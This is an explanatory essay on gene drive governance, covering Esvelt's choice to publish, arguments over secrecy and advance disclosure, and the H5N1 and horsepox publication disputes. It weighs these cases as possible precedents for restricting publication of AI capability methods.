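# Gene drive governance and the case for restricting publication of AI methods

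## What is a gene drive, and what would make its governance a precedent for AI?

A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population even if it slightly harms its carriers. Gene drives occur in nature, and biologists have studied them for more than fifty years. Around 2014, the gene-editing tool CRISPR made it realistic to build them to order, and scientists, regulators and campaigners began to argue over what to publish, what to review and whether to stop the work. AI researchers now face a similar question about whether to withhold methods that make AI systems more capable. The gene drive debate is a natural place to look for guidance because it started before anyone had a working CRISPR drive. Whether it offers any depends on how drives work, what people feared from them and what we mean by a precedent.

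### How a drive spreads

Most animals carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent, on a pair of matching chromosomes. A parent passes on one of its two copies more or less at random, so each copy has a 50% chance of reaching a given offspring. A variant that neither helps nor harms its carriers therefore tends to stay about as common as it was, and a harmful one tends to become rarer.

The kind of drive at the centre of the debate gets around this by copying itself. When an animal inherits the drive from one parent and an ordinary chromosome from the other, the drive produces an enzyme that cuts the ordinary chromosome at the matching place. The cell then repairs the break using the chromosome with the drive as a template, which leaves the drive on both chromosomes. If this happens in the cells that give rise to eggs or sperm, nearly all the offspring inherit the drive instead of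 half.

An idealised example shows how fast a drive can spread. In it, the copying never fails, the drive doesn't reduce its carriers' survival or reproduction, and the animals mate at random. The 2024 modelling paper *Controlling the frequency dynamics of homing gene drives for intermediate outcomes* notes that with perfect copying, a carrier produces only eggs or sperm that contain the drive. So only animals that inherited a drive-free copy from both parents can pass one on. If a share *q* of all the gene copies in the population lacks the drive, random mating makes the share of such animals *q* × *q*. The drive-free share of gene copies therefore falls from *q* to *q*² in one generation, then to *q*⁴, then to *q*⁸.

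If the drive starts at 1%, *q* is 0.99. Over the next nine generations, the drive rises to about 2%, 4%, 8%, 15%, 28%, 47%, 72%, 92% and 99%. An ordinary neutral gene that started at 1% would still be at about 1%.

The early figures roughly double each generation because a rare drive is nearly always paired with an ordinary chromosome, and copying turns one drive into two. A drive can therefore spread even if it does its carriers some harm. If carriers left a tenth fewer offspring, the drive would still multiply by about 1.8 in each generation while it was rare. Starting at 0.1% instead of 1% delays the spread by only three or four generations. This is why escapes from laboratories are a worry, although a handful of escaped animals might die without mating.

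Real drives would spread more slowly because copying sometimes fails, carriers may be less fertile, and some animals may be resistant. Researchers expected in 2014 that a new drive would typically need dozens of generations to affect a substantial part of a population, unless people released enough carriers to make up a substantial part of it from the start. This might take a year or less in some insects and other invertebrates, and centuries in species with long generations. Drives work only in species that reproduce sexually, which rules out viruses and bacteria, and human generations are far too long for a drive to be a practical way of altering people.

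### What CRISPR changed, and what people wanted and feared

In 2003, the biologist Austin Burt proposed building gene drives from enzymes that cut DNA, but researchers found it very hard to make an enzyme cut efficiently at a place of their choosing. CRISPR largely solved that problem when it became available as an editing tool in 2012. Kevin Esvelt and colleagues (2014) described what it might make possible in *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations*, publishing the idea before any laboratory had demonstrated it. By the time the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reported on the field in 2016, laboratories had built drives in yeast, fruit flies and two species of mosquito. Preliminary evidence suggested that such drives could spread a gene through nearly 100% of a population. However, one of the mosquito drives was inherited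 at only the ordinary rate in some cases, and the Academies' committee judged that a few laboratory results could not justify releasing the modified organisms into the wild.

Malaria is the main reason for wanting drives. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, published in August 2026, cites World Health Organization (WHO) estimates of 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with 95% of the burden in Africa. A drive could collapse the mosquito population or make the mosquitoes unable to transmit the parasite. Either effect would sustain itself, whereas bed nets and spraying need new money every year, and mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides. Conservationists are also interested in using drives against the rats or mice that people have brought to remote islands. These drives could replace poison, which costs millions of dollars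 to spread and can kill other animals. Esvelt and colleagues also suggested spreading protective genes through amphibians threatened by a fungus, and making pests vulnerable again to existing pesticides.

Gene drives raise both hopes and fears because they are designed to spread altered genes through wild populations, which breeders and genetic engineers have usually tried to prevent. The National Academies warned that a mosquito that could no longer carry dengue might become a better host for another virus, and that suppressing a foreign weed might remove habitat for native species or make room for a tougher invader. Some of these effects could be irreversible even if a later drive restored the original gene. Insects carrying a drive would also cross borders into countries that had never agreed to them. Some people object in principle to wiping out a species, whatever the ecological forecast.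 The National Academies committee found that researchers were learning to build drives faster than they were learning to predict the ecological consequences.

Those consequences remain untested because, as of November 2026, engineered drives are still in laboratories and enclosures. Think Global Health reported that nobody had released gene-drive mosquitoes into the wild in Africa, and *Malaria control*, a November 2 explainer from the news site SciDev.Net, described the research as still "nearing Africa".

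### Hazardous knowledge and the four points of control

Gene drive research is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. These can be hard to separate even in principle, because a health ministry would need largely the same knowledge to suppress a mosquito as someone else would need to suppress a useful insect.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the danger in knowledge itself, and it is now the usual one. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help somebody cause it. Bostrom distinguished several forms. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous if a capable reader can work out the details, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough to prompt others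 to pursue it. Drawing attention to something already in print can add to the risk, because it helps someone who wants to do harm choose among countless options. Bostrom added that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, since an adversary who notices the secrecy may conclude that the information is valuable.

These distinctions matter for publication policy because an author can cut data from a paper and still publish the rest, while a paper whose main content is an idea may have little left without it. For a biologist who already used CRISPR in 2014, the idea that it could power a gene drive was arguably a large part of the information. Much the same may be true of a capability-relevant method in AI, meaning a technique for training, running or extending AI systems that makes them able to do more, including harmful things. Such a method can sometimes fit in a paragraph. By contrast,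 a finished model's weights, the numbers set by training, are pure data that nobody can reconstruct from a description. Bostrom's catalogue helps to describe a case for secrecy but does not make one, because he did not try to weigh the harms of information against its benefits.

Both fields have four points of control where a rule can apply, and publication is only one of them.

| Point of control | Gene drives | AI |
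|---|---|---|
| Doing the research | A biosafety committee reviews an experiment before it begins | A company or regulator decides whether a training run goes ahead |
| Publishing it | Authors or editors hold back a paper or some of its details | A company keeps a training method to itself |
| Obtaining materials or models | A laboratory limits who may receive drive-carrying insects | A developer limits who may use a model or download its weights |
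| Using the result in the world | A national authority permits or refuses an environmental release | A law limits what people may do with a model |

WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) assigns responsibilities to governments, laboratory heads, research institutions, editors and private companies, and recommends reducing risk throughout a project instead of at a single checkpoint. Editors have the least guidance. Many voluntarily consider whether a manuscript could be misused, but WHO acknowledges that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits.

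Someone who has read every paper on gene drives still has to build one, breed the animals and release them into the wild. An authority may be able to intervene at any of these stages, except when a release is accidental. If these later controls are strong, restricting publication is less necessary. So a decision by gene drive researchers to publish freely would not show that AI researchers can safely do the same, unless a comparable barrier stands between reading about an AI method and doing harm with it. The need for expensive computing hardware may be such a barrier for some methods, but it is a much weaker one for methods designed to need less hardware.

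### What "precedent" can mean

People who call the gene drive case a precedent may be making any of three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest claim is that a scientific community has at least once delayed an experiment or submitted to outside review. A single example, whether or not it turned out well, is enough to disprove the claim that scientists never accept such constraints.

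A stronger claim is that gene drive governance worked, but the record makes this hard to establish. No engineered drive has damaged an ecosystem, but good governance may not be the reason. Drives that function outside a cage are difficult to make, few groups have tried, and no country has yet had one in the wild. Any of these might explain the good record. To separate these explanations from the effect of governance, one would want to know what would have happened if the field had made other choices, which nobody can observe.

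The third claim is that the reasons behind gene drive policy also apply to AI. An argument about AI publication needs this claim, which can be false even if the policy succeeded. A policy may have worked for gene drives because insects take weeks to breed, whereas anyone can copy software in seconds. A reason to restrict publication could also be weak for gene drives but strong for AI. If restriction made little sense in biology because the later checks were good, a field without good later checks might have more cause to restrict publication. The precedent would then support the opposite of what the biologists did.

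Writers on AI policy have mostly worked through these difficulties by comparing AI with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, including early attempts to control nuclear technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Critics of the comparison can point out that AI is software with uses across the whole economy, that private companies lead its development, that inspectors would struggle to monitor it, and that there has been no Hiroshima to create agreement about the danger. Many of the reviewed works accept these differences and conclude that nobody should simply copy an institution such as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

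Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that much of its value does not depend on the two technologies being closely alike. It provides concepts for describing rivalry over AI, such as deterrence, and warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. It also widens the range of policies that people are willing to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body.

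This seems right about concepts and imagination, which require little more than proof that somebody once thought or tried something. It is less convincing about warnings. The Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if a rival would object to an AI agreement for the same reason the Soviet Union objected to the plan, which is a narrow claim of similarity. Also, if a comparison counts as useful whether the two cases match or differ, its usefulness is no evidence that a particular policy would work. Hatz reports the same caution from the literature, that history offers no counterfactuals and a single case is a sample of one.

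The lessons that studies of nuclear secrecy offer for AI depend on the exact comparison. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade his colleagues to keep quiet about fission. Katja Grace, in a 2015 study that Hatz summarises, found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best, though his efforts probably contributed to later censorship and made physicists think harder about the uses of their work. Toby Ord (2022) was more pessimistic. Because Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, he inferred that key ideas about AI would leak to rivals even under wartime security. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) objected that secrecy can damage deliberation within organisations and the trust that cooperation needs.

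These examples differ too much to support a general finding that secrecy fails. Szilárd asked scientists to keep quiet voluntarily about an idea, the Manhattan Project was a state programme trying to keep its designs from a determined rival, and Zaidi and Dafoe were concerned with what secrecy does to politics even when it holds. A proposal to withhold an AI method might resemble any of these. A company that wants a few months to prepare defences needs much less secrecy than a government that wants to keep a rival from ever learning the method, so a leak that would ruin the government's plan might hardly matter to the company.

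## Did gene drive researchers withhold their designs?

Gene drive researchers mostly did not withhold their designs. Kevin Esvelt, then at Harvard's Wyss Institute, kept the idea of a CRISPR gene drive to himself for about a month in 2013. He and three colleagues published it openly more than a year later, before anyone had built such a drive, along with proposals for containing and reversing one. Most gene drive researchers did keep their next planned experiments secret, both then and for years afterwards.

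### The decision to publish

Esvelt has often described how he reached the decision. He was excited by the idea at first and woke up the next day terrified. In *We can change the DNA of an entire species — in the wild*, an episode of the podcast Should This Exist?, he recalled asking whether he could tell anyone, how likely someone else was to discover the same thing, and how seriously a person could misuse it. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said he told nobody, not even his adviser, the geneticist George Church, until he was confident that the technology favoured defence over attack. Pollack and Cobb (2022) write in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that he kept silent for a month.

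Esvelt then involved more people. Church, Andrea Smidler and Flaminia Catteruccia became his co-authors, participants at a January 2014 workshop on synthetic biology discussed how drives might affect various ecosystems, and the team consulted environmental organisations that had concerns. *Concerning RNA-guided gene drives for the alteration of wild populations* concluded that "full transparency and early engagement with the public" would serve the technology best. It appeared on 17 July 2014, alongside a companion article for policymakers in *Science*, whose lead author was Kenneth Oye, a political scientist at MIT. Three of the technical paper's four authors had also applied for a patent, so publishing the method did not mean giving up all control over who used it.

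Esvelt and colleagues' most practical reason for publishing was that the idea would not have stayed secret for long. Burt had published his proposal in 2003, and they pointed out that any of the growing number of laboratories with CRISPR expertise could try to carry it out. They thought someone would almost certainly try it in mosquitoes, in the hope of stopping malaria and dengue. If they were right, withholding their design would have meant that the public first heard of CRISPR drives from a laboratory that had already made one.

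In the companion article, Oye, Esvelt and their co-authors also argued that when a technology affects a shared environment, researchers should publish its concepts and applications before anyone constructs, tests or releases anything. This would give people time to debate whether to use it at all, researchers time to study the uncertainties and develop safeguards, and governments time to adapt their rules. US rules did not cover gene drives as dual-use research. Few if any studies had examined what a drive might do to species other than mosquitoes, even though several published designs could have caused extinctions if someone had applied them to a vulnerable species.

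Lead time helps only if it is long enough to use, which weakens this argument. The first CRISPR drive in an animal appeared in a San Diego laboratory about five months after the two papers, which gave scientists enough time to start talking but gave governments far too little time to change a regulation.

### Whether drives favour defence

Esvelt would have been less open about a more dangerous invention. He told 80,000 Hours that a drive is "slow, obvious, and easily countered", and that it is hard to do serious harm with a weapon like that. It is slow because it passes only from parents to offspring, and he estimated that it grows roughly one and a half times per generation. It is obvious because CRISPR does not occur naturally in sexually reproducing organisms, so anyone who sequences a carrier's DNA can see that it was engineered. It is easily countered, in his view, because a defender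 can adapt a harmful drive into a second one that spreads just as well and overwrites the first. The 2014 companion article also argued that a saboteur would struggle to alter crops or livestock unnoticed where seed companies and breeders control reproduction, though it conceded that countries without such systems might be more vulnerable.

The claim about speed is the most reliable because it follows from how inheritance works. In *Risks associated with CRISPR homing gene drive*, the biologist Virginie Courtier-Orgogozo (2025) cites models in which a drive spreads through a whole population in 10 to 15 generations, or a couple of years for many insects. A defender would have to notice the drive, build a response and breed enough insects to deliver it within that time.

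A gene drive may be harder to notice than Esvelt's summary suggests. It is obvious only to someone sequencing the right species in the right place, and Courtier-Orgogozo notes that a release of insects can easily escape attention. She expects monitoring to be especially difficult in poor countries and politically unstable areas.

The claim about countermeasures had the least evidence when Esvelt acted on it, because in 2014 nobody had built a CRISPR drive, let alone an antidote. He and his colleagues later built both in yeast, which they considered the safest organism for the test. One drive disabled a gene, a second overwrote the first, and Esvelt says both worked perfectly. Stopping a drive in wild insects is harder. Courtier-Orgogozo reports that in some models a drive is unstoppable, depending on how much it harms its carriers, when defenders respond and how the population is spread out.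 In a 2024 experiment with mosquitoes in large cages, researchers used a different kind of countermeasure to stop a drive from spreading. They had to add protective males every three or four days for weeks, and the drive was still present after more than 200 days. Even if defenders stop a drive, it may leave lasting ecological damage.

So Esvelt's judgement was reasonable but partly untested. It also applies better to sabotage than to accidents. Someone planning an attack would probably be put off by a weapon that takes years to work and that the victim may be able to trace and reverse, but these drawbacks don't stop a laboratory from letting a few flies escape by accident.

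The order of events matters when the case is cited as a precedent for publishing AI methods. Esvelt first assessed privately whether the idea favoured attackers, and became open after deciding that it did not. An AI researcher who followed the same procedure could decide that a particular training method did favour attackers and keep quiet, much as Esvelt would restrict some information about pandemic pathogens. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that "invent the defence first" is a rule for AI as well as biology. But he had no settled advice on whether someone who discovers a technology that favours attack, and expects others to find it soon, should tell anyone.

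### The case for confidentiality

The neuroscientist David Gurwitz disagreed with the decision in a 2014 letter to *Science*. According to the news site Splinter's *This scientist is trying to stop a lab-created global disaster*, he argued that scientists should keep all technical information about gene drives confidential because it might serve nefarious purposes "in the wrong hands". Courtier-Orgogozo, citing Gurwitz, revived the idea in a narrower form in 2025. She would have scientific papers omit the details of how to apply drives to species that are not standard laboratory organisms, just as scientists do not publish instructions for making nuclear weapons.

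These are very different restrictions. The technical paper was already public when Gurwitz wrote, so a rule covering all technical information would have come too late to keep the central idea secret. Courtier-Orgogozo accepts that the idea is public and proposes restricting the practical knowledge that a malicious group would still lack. She regards getting a drive into an unfamiliar insect as one of the main obstacles for such a group. The argument that many laboratories could think of CRISPR drives for themselves therefore doesn't weaken her proposal, since thinking of a drive is much easier than making one work in a new species.

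However, many of the insects that people most want to alter are not standard laboratory species, so the rule would also hide methods that malaria and crop researchers need to learn from one another. It would also come late, since Courtier-Orgogozo lists ten species in which researchers had published working drives of this kind by 2024, including four mosquitoes and two fruit pests. Some of that experience would presumably help with other insects.

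Esvelt told Splinter in 2016 that deliberate misuse is a far smaller risk than a devastating mistake by a scientist who does not see the danger. This is his main disagreement with Gurwitz. Each published detail may help someone malicious, but if the greater danger is a careless scientist, secrecy makes it worse, because people who have never heard of gene drives will not take precautions against creating one. Events over the next few months gave some support to Esvelt's view, at least about carelessness.

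Others wanted secrecy for less respectable reasons. Oye recalled a scientist at a 2014 National Academies meeting saying, in effect, "don't tell the Muggles", the Harry Potter word for people without magic. The scientist seems to have worried about how the public would react. Withholding information from the public while specialists talk freely would do little to prevent the misuse that troubled Gurwitz, since specialists are best able to misuse a drive.

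Researchers do seem to have held back on one subject, the malicious use of gene drives. Relatively few articles discuss it, which Courtier-Orgogozo attributes partly to a wish not to spread dangerous ideas. Nobody knows how much this restraint has achieved, because nobody can count the papers that people decided not to write. Courtier-Orgogozo wants more theoretical work on misuse, as did Oye and his colleagues, who proposed in 2014 that teams of experts be asked to develop scenarios.

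### The fruit fly experiment

On 28 December 2014, Valentino Gantz and his doctoral adviser Ethan Bier, at the University of California, San Diego, looked at a batch of newly hatched fruit flies. Under ordinary inheritance, a quarter of them should have been pale yellow. Bohannon (2015) reported that only yellow flies emerged and that the two men submitted a paper to *Science* three days later. PBS's *Let's talk about designer critters, not designer babies* described the result as the first successful CRISPR gene drive in the germ line of fruit flies.

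Genetic Literacy Project's *Debating perils and promise of gene editing* (2015) recounts two reactions to the paper, which appeared in March 2015. Esvelt's first word was "Crap!", because escaped flies could have spread the mutation through a wild population. Anthony James, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Irvine, wrote to the authors, "Can we use it in mosquitoes?" By November, James, Gantz, Bier and others had reported a drive in a mosquito that carries malaria.

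Pollack and Cobb say that Gantz and Bier worked separately from Esvelt's group. The dates do not prove this, because Esvelt's paper had been public for five months when Gantz and Bier's flies hatched. If Pollack and Cobb are right, Gantz and Bier did not need the paper, and Esvelt would have gained little by withholding it, perhaps a few months in which only the people building CRISPR drives in flies were thinking about them.

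Pollack and Cobb also report that the San Diego group considered not publishing. Both groups had doubts about making the discovery public, but both published. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* uses gene drives as an example of how one party acting alone can release information that others would rather withhold. The more people who have the information, the more likely it is that someone will publish it. Esvelt's month of silence could protect the idea only while nobody else had it. After that, withholding it would have required an agreement between competing laboratories that may not have known about each other's work.

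The argument over the San Diego paper was about safety warnings. Before publication, a reporter sent a copy to Church. According to Splinter, Church and Esvelt were horrified that it barely discussed precautions. Gantz and Bier had taken care with their own flies, though not enough in Esvelt's opinion, and the draft gave little advice to anyone who might repeat the work. The published version was much more cautionary. Church and Esvelt had wanted the paper to contain more information, and they got it only because the reporter happened to share the manuscript. By then the experiment was over, and the three days between result and submission had left almost no time for outside advice. Later in 2015, a larger group that included Bier published recommendations for laboratory safeguards.

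By June 2016, laboratories had built gene drives in four species. Church and Esvelt's group built the yeast drive after making its ideas public. Esvelt had hoped that other teams would also let scientists and the public examine their proposals in advance, but most did not.

### Publishing plans before experiments

From 2016 Esvelt campaigned for advance disclosure, the practice of publishing a research plan before the experiment so that others can object or improve it. This goes further than publishing the general idea of a drive, as he had done in 2014, because scientists must disclose each new experiment and let competitors see what they are about to try. With Oye and the social scientist Sam Weiss Evans, he launched a website called Responsive Science, where he wanted rival groups to post their plans for comment. MIT Technology Review's *Meet the Moralist Policing Gene Drives, a Technology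 That Messes with Evolution* (2016) reported that he had begun with two papers of his own, including an idea for making drives safer to test.

Esvelt gave several reasons for doing research openly. *Open until dangerous* argues that small teams of specialists cannot reliably foresee the consequences of their work, yet the scientific system punishes them for sharing plans with people who might spot what they miss. It suggests that gene drives could serve as a test case for changing those incentives. In *Precaution*, a 2017 letter to *Science* replying to a group of authors, Esvelt agreed with them that precaution is compatible with support for science, but thought they had overlooked open research as a way to both improve safety and speed up discovery.

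His ethical argument is clearest in *How transparent should gene drive research be?* (2018). A patient can refuse a drug that a company developed in secret, but people who live among altered mosquitoes cannot opt out. Early decisions in the laboratory determine what kind of mosquito they will get, so consulting them only once the product is finished gives them little say.

Esvelt's best evidence that consultation improves research comes from a project that does not use a gene drive. Mice Against Ticks aims to reduce tick-borne disease on Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard by making the islands' mice immune. Esvelt took the idea to residents before starting even the early experiments, and he reports that town meetings led to several design changes. Courtier-Orgogozo adds that residents identified possible ecological consequences that the researchers had missed. This supports the claim that outsiders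 notice things researchers miss, but it is weaker support for advance disclosure as a general rule, because the project involved two small American islands and was run by the rule's chief advocate. A malaria programme would have to consult people across many countries.

### The malaria calculation

The 2018 article also estimates the harm from secrecy, assuming that a gene drive could prevent half of all malaria cases and that secretive research creates a 1% chance of delaying its approval by ten years. Esvelt concluded that researchers' failure to disclose their plans should be expected to cause 10 million avoidable cases, 25,000 of them fatal.

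The arithmetic is correct. A 1% chance of a ten-year delay is an average delay of a tenth of a year. In *Principles for gene drive research*, Emerson, James and colleagues (2017) give about 212 million infections for 2015 and a death every minute, or roughly 526,000 deaths a year. Half of one-tenth of those figures is 10.6 million cases and 26,000 deaths. With the WHO estimates for 2024, the result rises to about 14 million cases and 30,000 deaths.

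Esvelt did not derive the 1% figure from anything, and his wording ("even a 1% chance") suggests that he picked it because most readers would think it low. More importantly, the calculated benefit depends on how much more likely a long delay is under secrecy than under openness. An accident or a scandal over hidden research might turn the public against gene drives for a decade. But a published plan could also give opponents an earlier target, or lead a government to impose a ban before researchers had any results to show. If openness also carried a 1% chance of a ten-year delay, the calculated benefit would disappear.

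If the ordinary work of posting plans, waiting for comments and answering them delayed eventual approval by more than a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, then by Esvelt's own figures advance disclosure would cause more deaths than it prevented. He would reply that criticism speeds up research by preventing wasted work. That may be true, but the calculation does not include it.

Esvelt's estimate of the harm from delay also assumes that an effective drive will be developed. The malaria project Target Malaria hoped in 2016 to release its mosquitoes by 2029, but Courtier-Orgogozo judged in 2025 that the technology was still not ready, largely because wild populations may evolve resistance. If there were only a one-in-five chance that a drive would ever halve malaria, Esvelt's totals would fall to 2 million cases and 5,000 deaths. Those totals are also for the whole field, and one laboratory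 that disclosed its plans could not prevent a scandal at another that kept its plans secret.

The calculation shows that when a disease kills half a million people a year, even a small chance of a long delay is worth some trouble to avoid. But it can't show that advance disclosure is the way to avoid it, because someone could use the same multiplication to argue for getting mosquitoes into the field faster, with less consultation.

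### Why advance disclosure stayed rare

In 2018 Esvelt still called preregistration, his other term for advance disclosure, "a rarity" in gene drive research. The obvious reason is that scientists fear being scooped. Credit goes to whoever publishes a result first, so a laboratory that posts its best idea risks losing it to a larger or faster rival. Evans, his partner in Responsive Science, told Splinter that thinking through the wider consequences of research takes time, but the usual measures of academic success reward speed.

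Esvelt could ignore the risk of being copied more easily than most researchers. He told the radio programme On the Media that his mouse project had received so much coverage that copying it would now look bad. He admitted that openness would be harder for the next person, who would be just as exposed to rivals but without the same publicity. The whole field shares the benefits of disclosure, such as fewer accidents and more public trust, but the laboratory that discloses bears the risk alone. Few laboratories will therefore volunteer to disclose, even if most would be happy with a rule that applied to everyone.

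Esvelt therefore looked to funders, which could make such a rule. If they insisted on making research proposals public, he told On the Media, it "would get us most of the way there". Church thought one major funder, such as the Gates Foundation, might be enough to start the process. The foundation had given Target Malaria more than $40 million and also supported Esvelt's work. But one of its officers, Fil Randazzo, told MIT Technology Review that he doubted it was practical for every idea to go up "for some kind of Web vote", and said the foundation had already been very transparent. Another official, Scott Miller, told Splinter it was premature to comment on specific proposals to regulate research.

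The expert bodies did not take up the proposal either. The National Academies' 2016 report left it out, to Esvelt's open frustration. Two years later, a scientific working group's paper, *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool*, acknowledged that researchers have an obligation to be transparent and warned that holding back data could feed distrust. It asked them to be "appropriately transparent", which a laboratory could arguably do by publishing its results after the experiment in the usual way.

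American researchers routinely register clinical trials in advance, and Esvelt thought gene drive researchers would do the same with their own work if journals, funders, policymakers, universities and the owners of intellectual property gave them reason to. Harvard and MIT had both filed patents on work by Esvelt that included gene drives, so in principle they could have made advance disclosure a condition of using that work.

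## When has biology restricted publication, and what was different?

Biologists have seldom restricted publication, and the best-known attempt to do so failed. In December 2011, the US government asked two research teams and two journals to leave the methods out of papers on bird flu. Four months later, the government backed full publication, partly because nobody had found a way to give the missing details only to the people who needed them. Kevin Esvelt, who had published his gene drive design, later argued against disclosing some pandemic research. A 2026 proposal would restrict certain data about viruses before AI developers can train on it.

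### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but it is deadly when it does infect someone. WHO had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths by February 2013, according to that year's Congressional Research Service report, *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. In 2011, two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) produced versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin submitted its paper to *Nature*. NIH did not realise that the results were dual use until the teams submitted the papers.

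The government sent both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an independent committee of experts. The first reviewers received them on 12 October, and the board deliberated for five and a half weeks, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. It unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The Department of Health and Human Services announced the request on 20 December. In a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), board members called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences.

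The request was not binding, and the department had no authority over either journal. The department had already failed once to dissuade a journal from publishing a paper that raised security concerns. Both editors agreed to wait, but Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* reported that they would not decide until the government explained how genuine researchers could get the missing details.

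On 20 January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible between mammals. They extended it by almost eight months and formally ended it a year after it began, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts. The pause covered research but not publication, and both papers appeared before it ended.

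WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including the researchers and representatives from countries where the virus was circulating. The group preferred to publish the papers in full, after a safety review and a campaign to explain the work to the public. On 29 and 30 March the US board met again to consider the revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The government agreed on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

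According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority supported publication because they thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, and new evidence suggested that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. They also feared that withholding the findings would damage international cooperation on flu. The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would directly help someone misuse the research, and that health agencies were poorly equipped to benefit from it soon.

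The board did not say how much weight it gave each reason, and some of its information came from a classified briefing, so outsiders cannot fully judge the decision. One member, Ken Berns, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work" and that no agency would take the job on. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that the board was wrong about the danger when it made its first request. A third of the voting members still opposed publishing one of the papers, and the majority said they would have had to reconsider if certain further information had been added.

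### Why selective sharing failed

The board intended flu laboratories and health agencies to get the details through a secure system, which the government promised to create. The Geneva group concluded that this option was "not viable" for the two papers. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, hold the information, and keep it confidential among laboratories in many countries. The Congressional Research Service added that the government would have needed rules for future applicants and penalties for passing the details on, including in later papers that built on them.

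Legal rules made it harder to limit distribution. The United States normally exempts basic research from export controls if researchers share it openly, so the flu researchers lost the exemption when they agreed to limit distribution. The public radio station WRVO (2012) reported that even the board's meeting to reconsider the papers required special licences from the American and Dutch governments. An international agreement from 2011 also linked access to flu virus samples to sharing the benefits of research on them. Countries might have stopped supplying samples if only readers approved by the US government could see the results.

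These problems came largely from a lack of preparation, and a government that had started years earlier might have solved some of them. The Geneva group accepted that such a system could be useful in future, and the US board, while recommending publication, urged the government to build one quickly.

The group also objected that a knowledgeable scientist could have worked out much of what the journals cut, because the teams had used familiar methods. Preparation would not have removed this objection. Bostrom's distinction between hazardous data and hazardous ideas was little help, because the published conclusion would have helped experts reconstruct the data. Redaction might still have slowed less capable readers. Michael Imperiale, who had served on the board, later defended temporary delay as an alternative to immediate free access, according to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research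 of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017).

The journals drew different lessons. *Science*'s editors supported an international system for sharing sensitive results with approved readers. *Nature*'s editors decided in 2012 that they would not redact key findings or send them only to selected recipients, because that would prevent other scientists from checking the work or building on it. In 2015 and 2016, *Nature* sought technical assessments of six worrying papers and did not reject any of them on grounds of risk. That may mean the papers were safe enough, but Imperiale doubted that editors and reviewers had the training to judge this.

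### Esvelt's case for silence about pandemic viruses

Esvelt set out his view of hazardous information in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (*PLoS Pathogens*, October 2018), after another team had assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, and published its methods. He accepted that the work was physically harmless and that specialists already knew it was possible. He objected that the horsepox paper and the news coverage spelled out the implications for people who would probably not have made the connection themselves.

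Esvelt applied the same caution to his own article, telling readers that he had deliberately left out the citations for a paragraph describing dangerous information that is already online. He argued that many authors linking to public material can together make dangerous details easy for anyone to find, even if each link seems nearly harmless. He wanted authors, reviewers, editors and journalists to become more careful, because one well-meaning scientist can release information that nobody can take back.

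Most of his proposals would take effect before publication. He wanted companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA more thoroughly, which is a control on materials. He also wanted independent experts to review plans for assembling viruses that can infect mammalian cells, in confidence and before the experiments began. In both the flu and horsepox disputes, people argued about safety after the work was done, when the only choice left was what to publish.

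A companion article, *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, also called for special review of such experiments, but with much more transparency. That is hard to achieve because publishing a dangerous plan for comment gives it to everyone. But if reviewers work in secret, outsiders cannot tell whether they are too lenient.

Esvelt had campaigned for gene drive researchers to publish their plans, but he preferred confidential review here. He explained that gene drives are slow, easy to detect and easy to overwrite with a second drive. A pandemic leaves much less time to respond. Scientists shared the first genome sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 on 10 January 2020, and WHO declared a pandemic in March. If overwriting works as Esvelt expects, the second drive also spreads by itself, whereas manufacturers have to produce a vaccine and health workers have to give it to people one at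 a time.

The number of people able to act is a less clear difference. Esvelt feared a world in which many individuals could each cause mass harm, and he thought better tools for assembling DNA were bringing it closer. But he had also thought gene drives were within reach of many laboratories. Viruses worried him because they combined wide access with fast, severe harm. If a thousand people can do something slow and reversible, society may have time to deal with the few who misuse it, but one person misusing a pandemic virus might be enough to cause mass harm.

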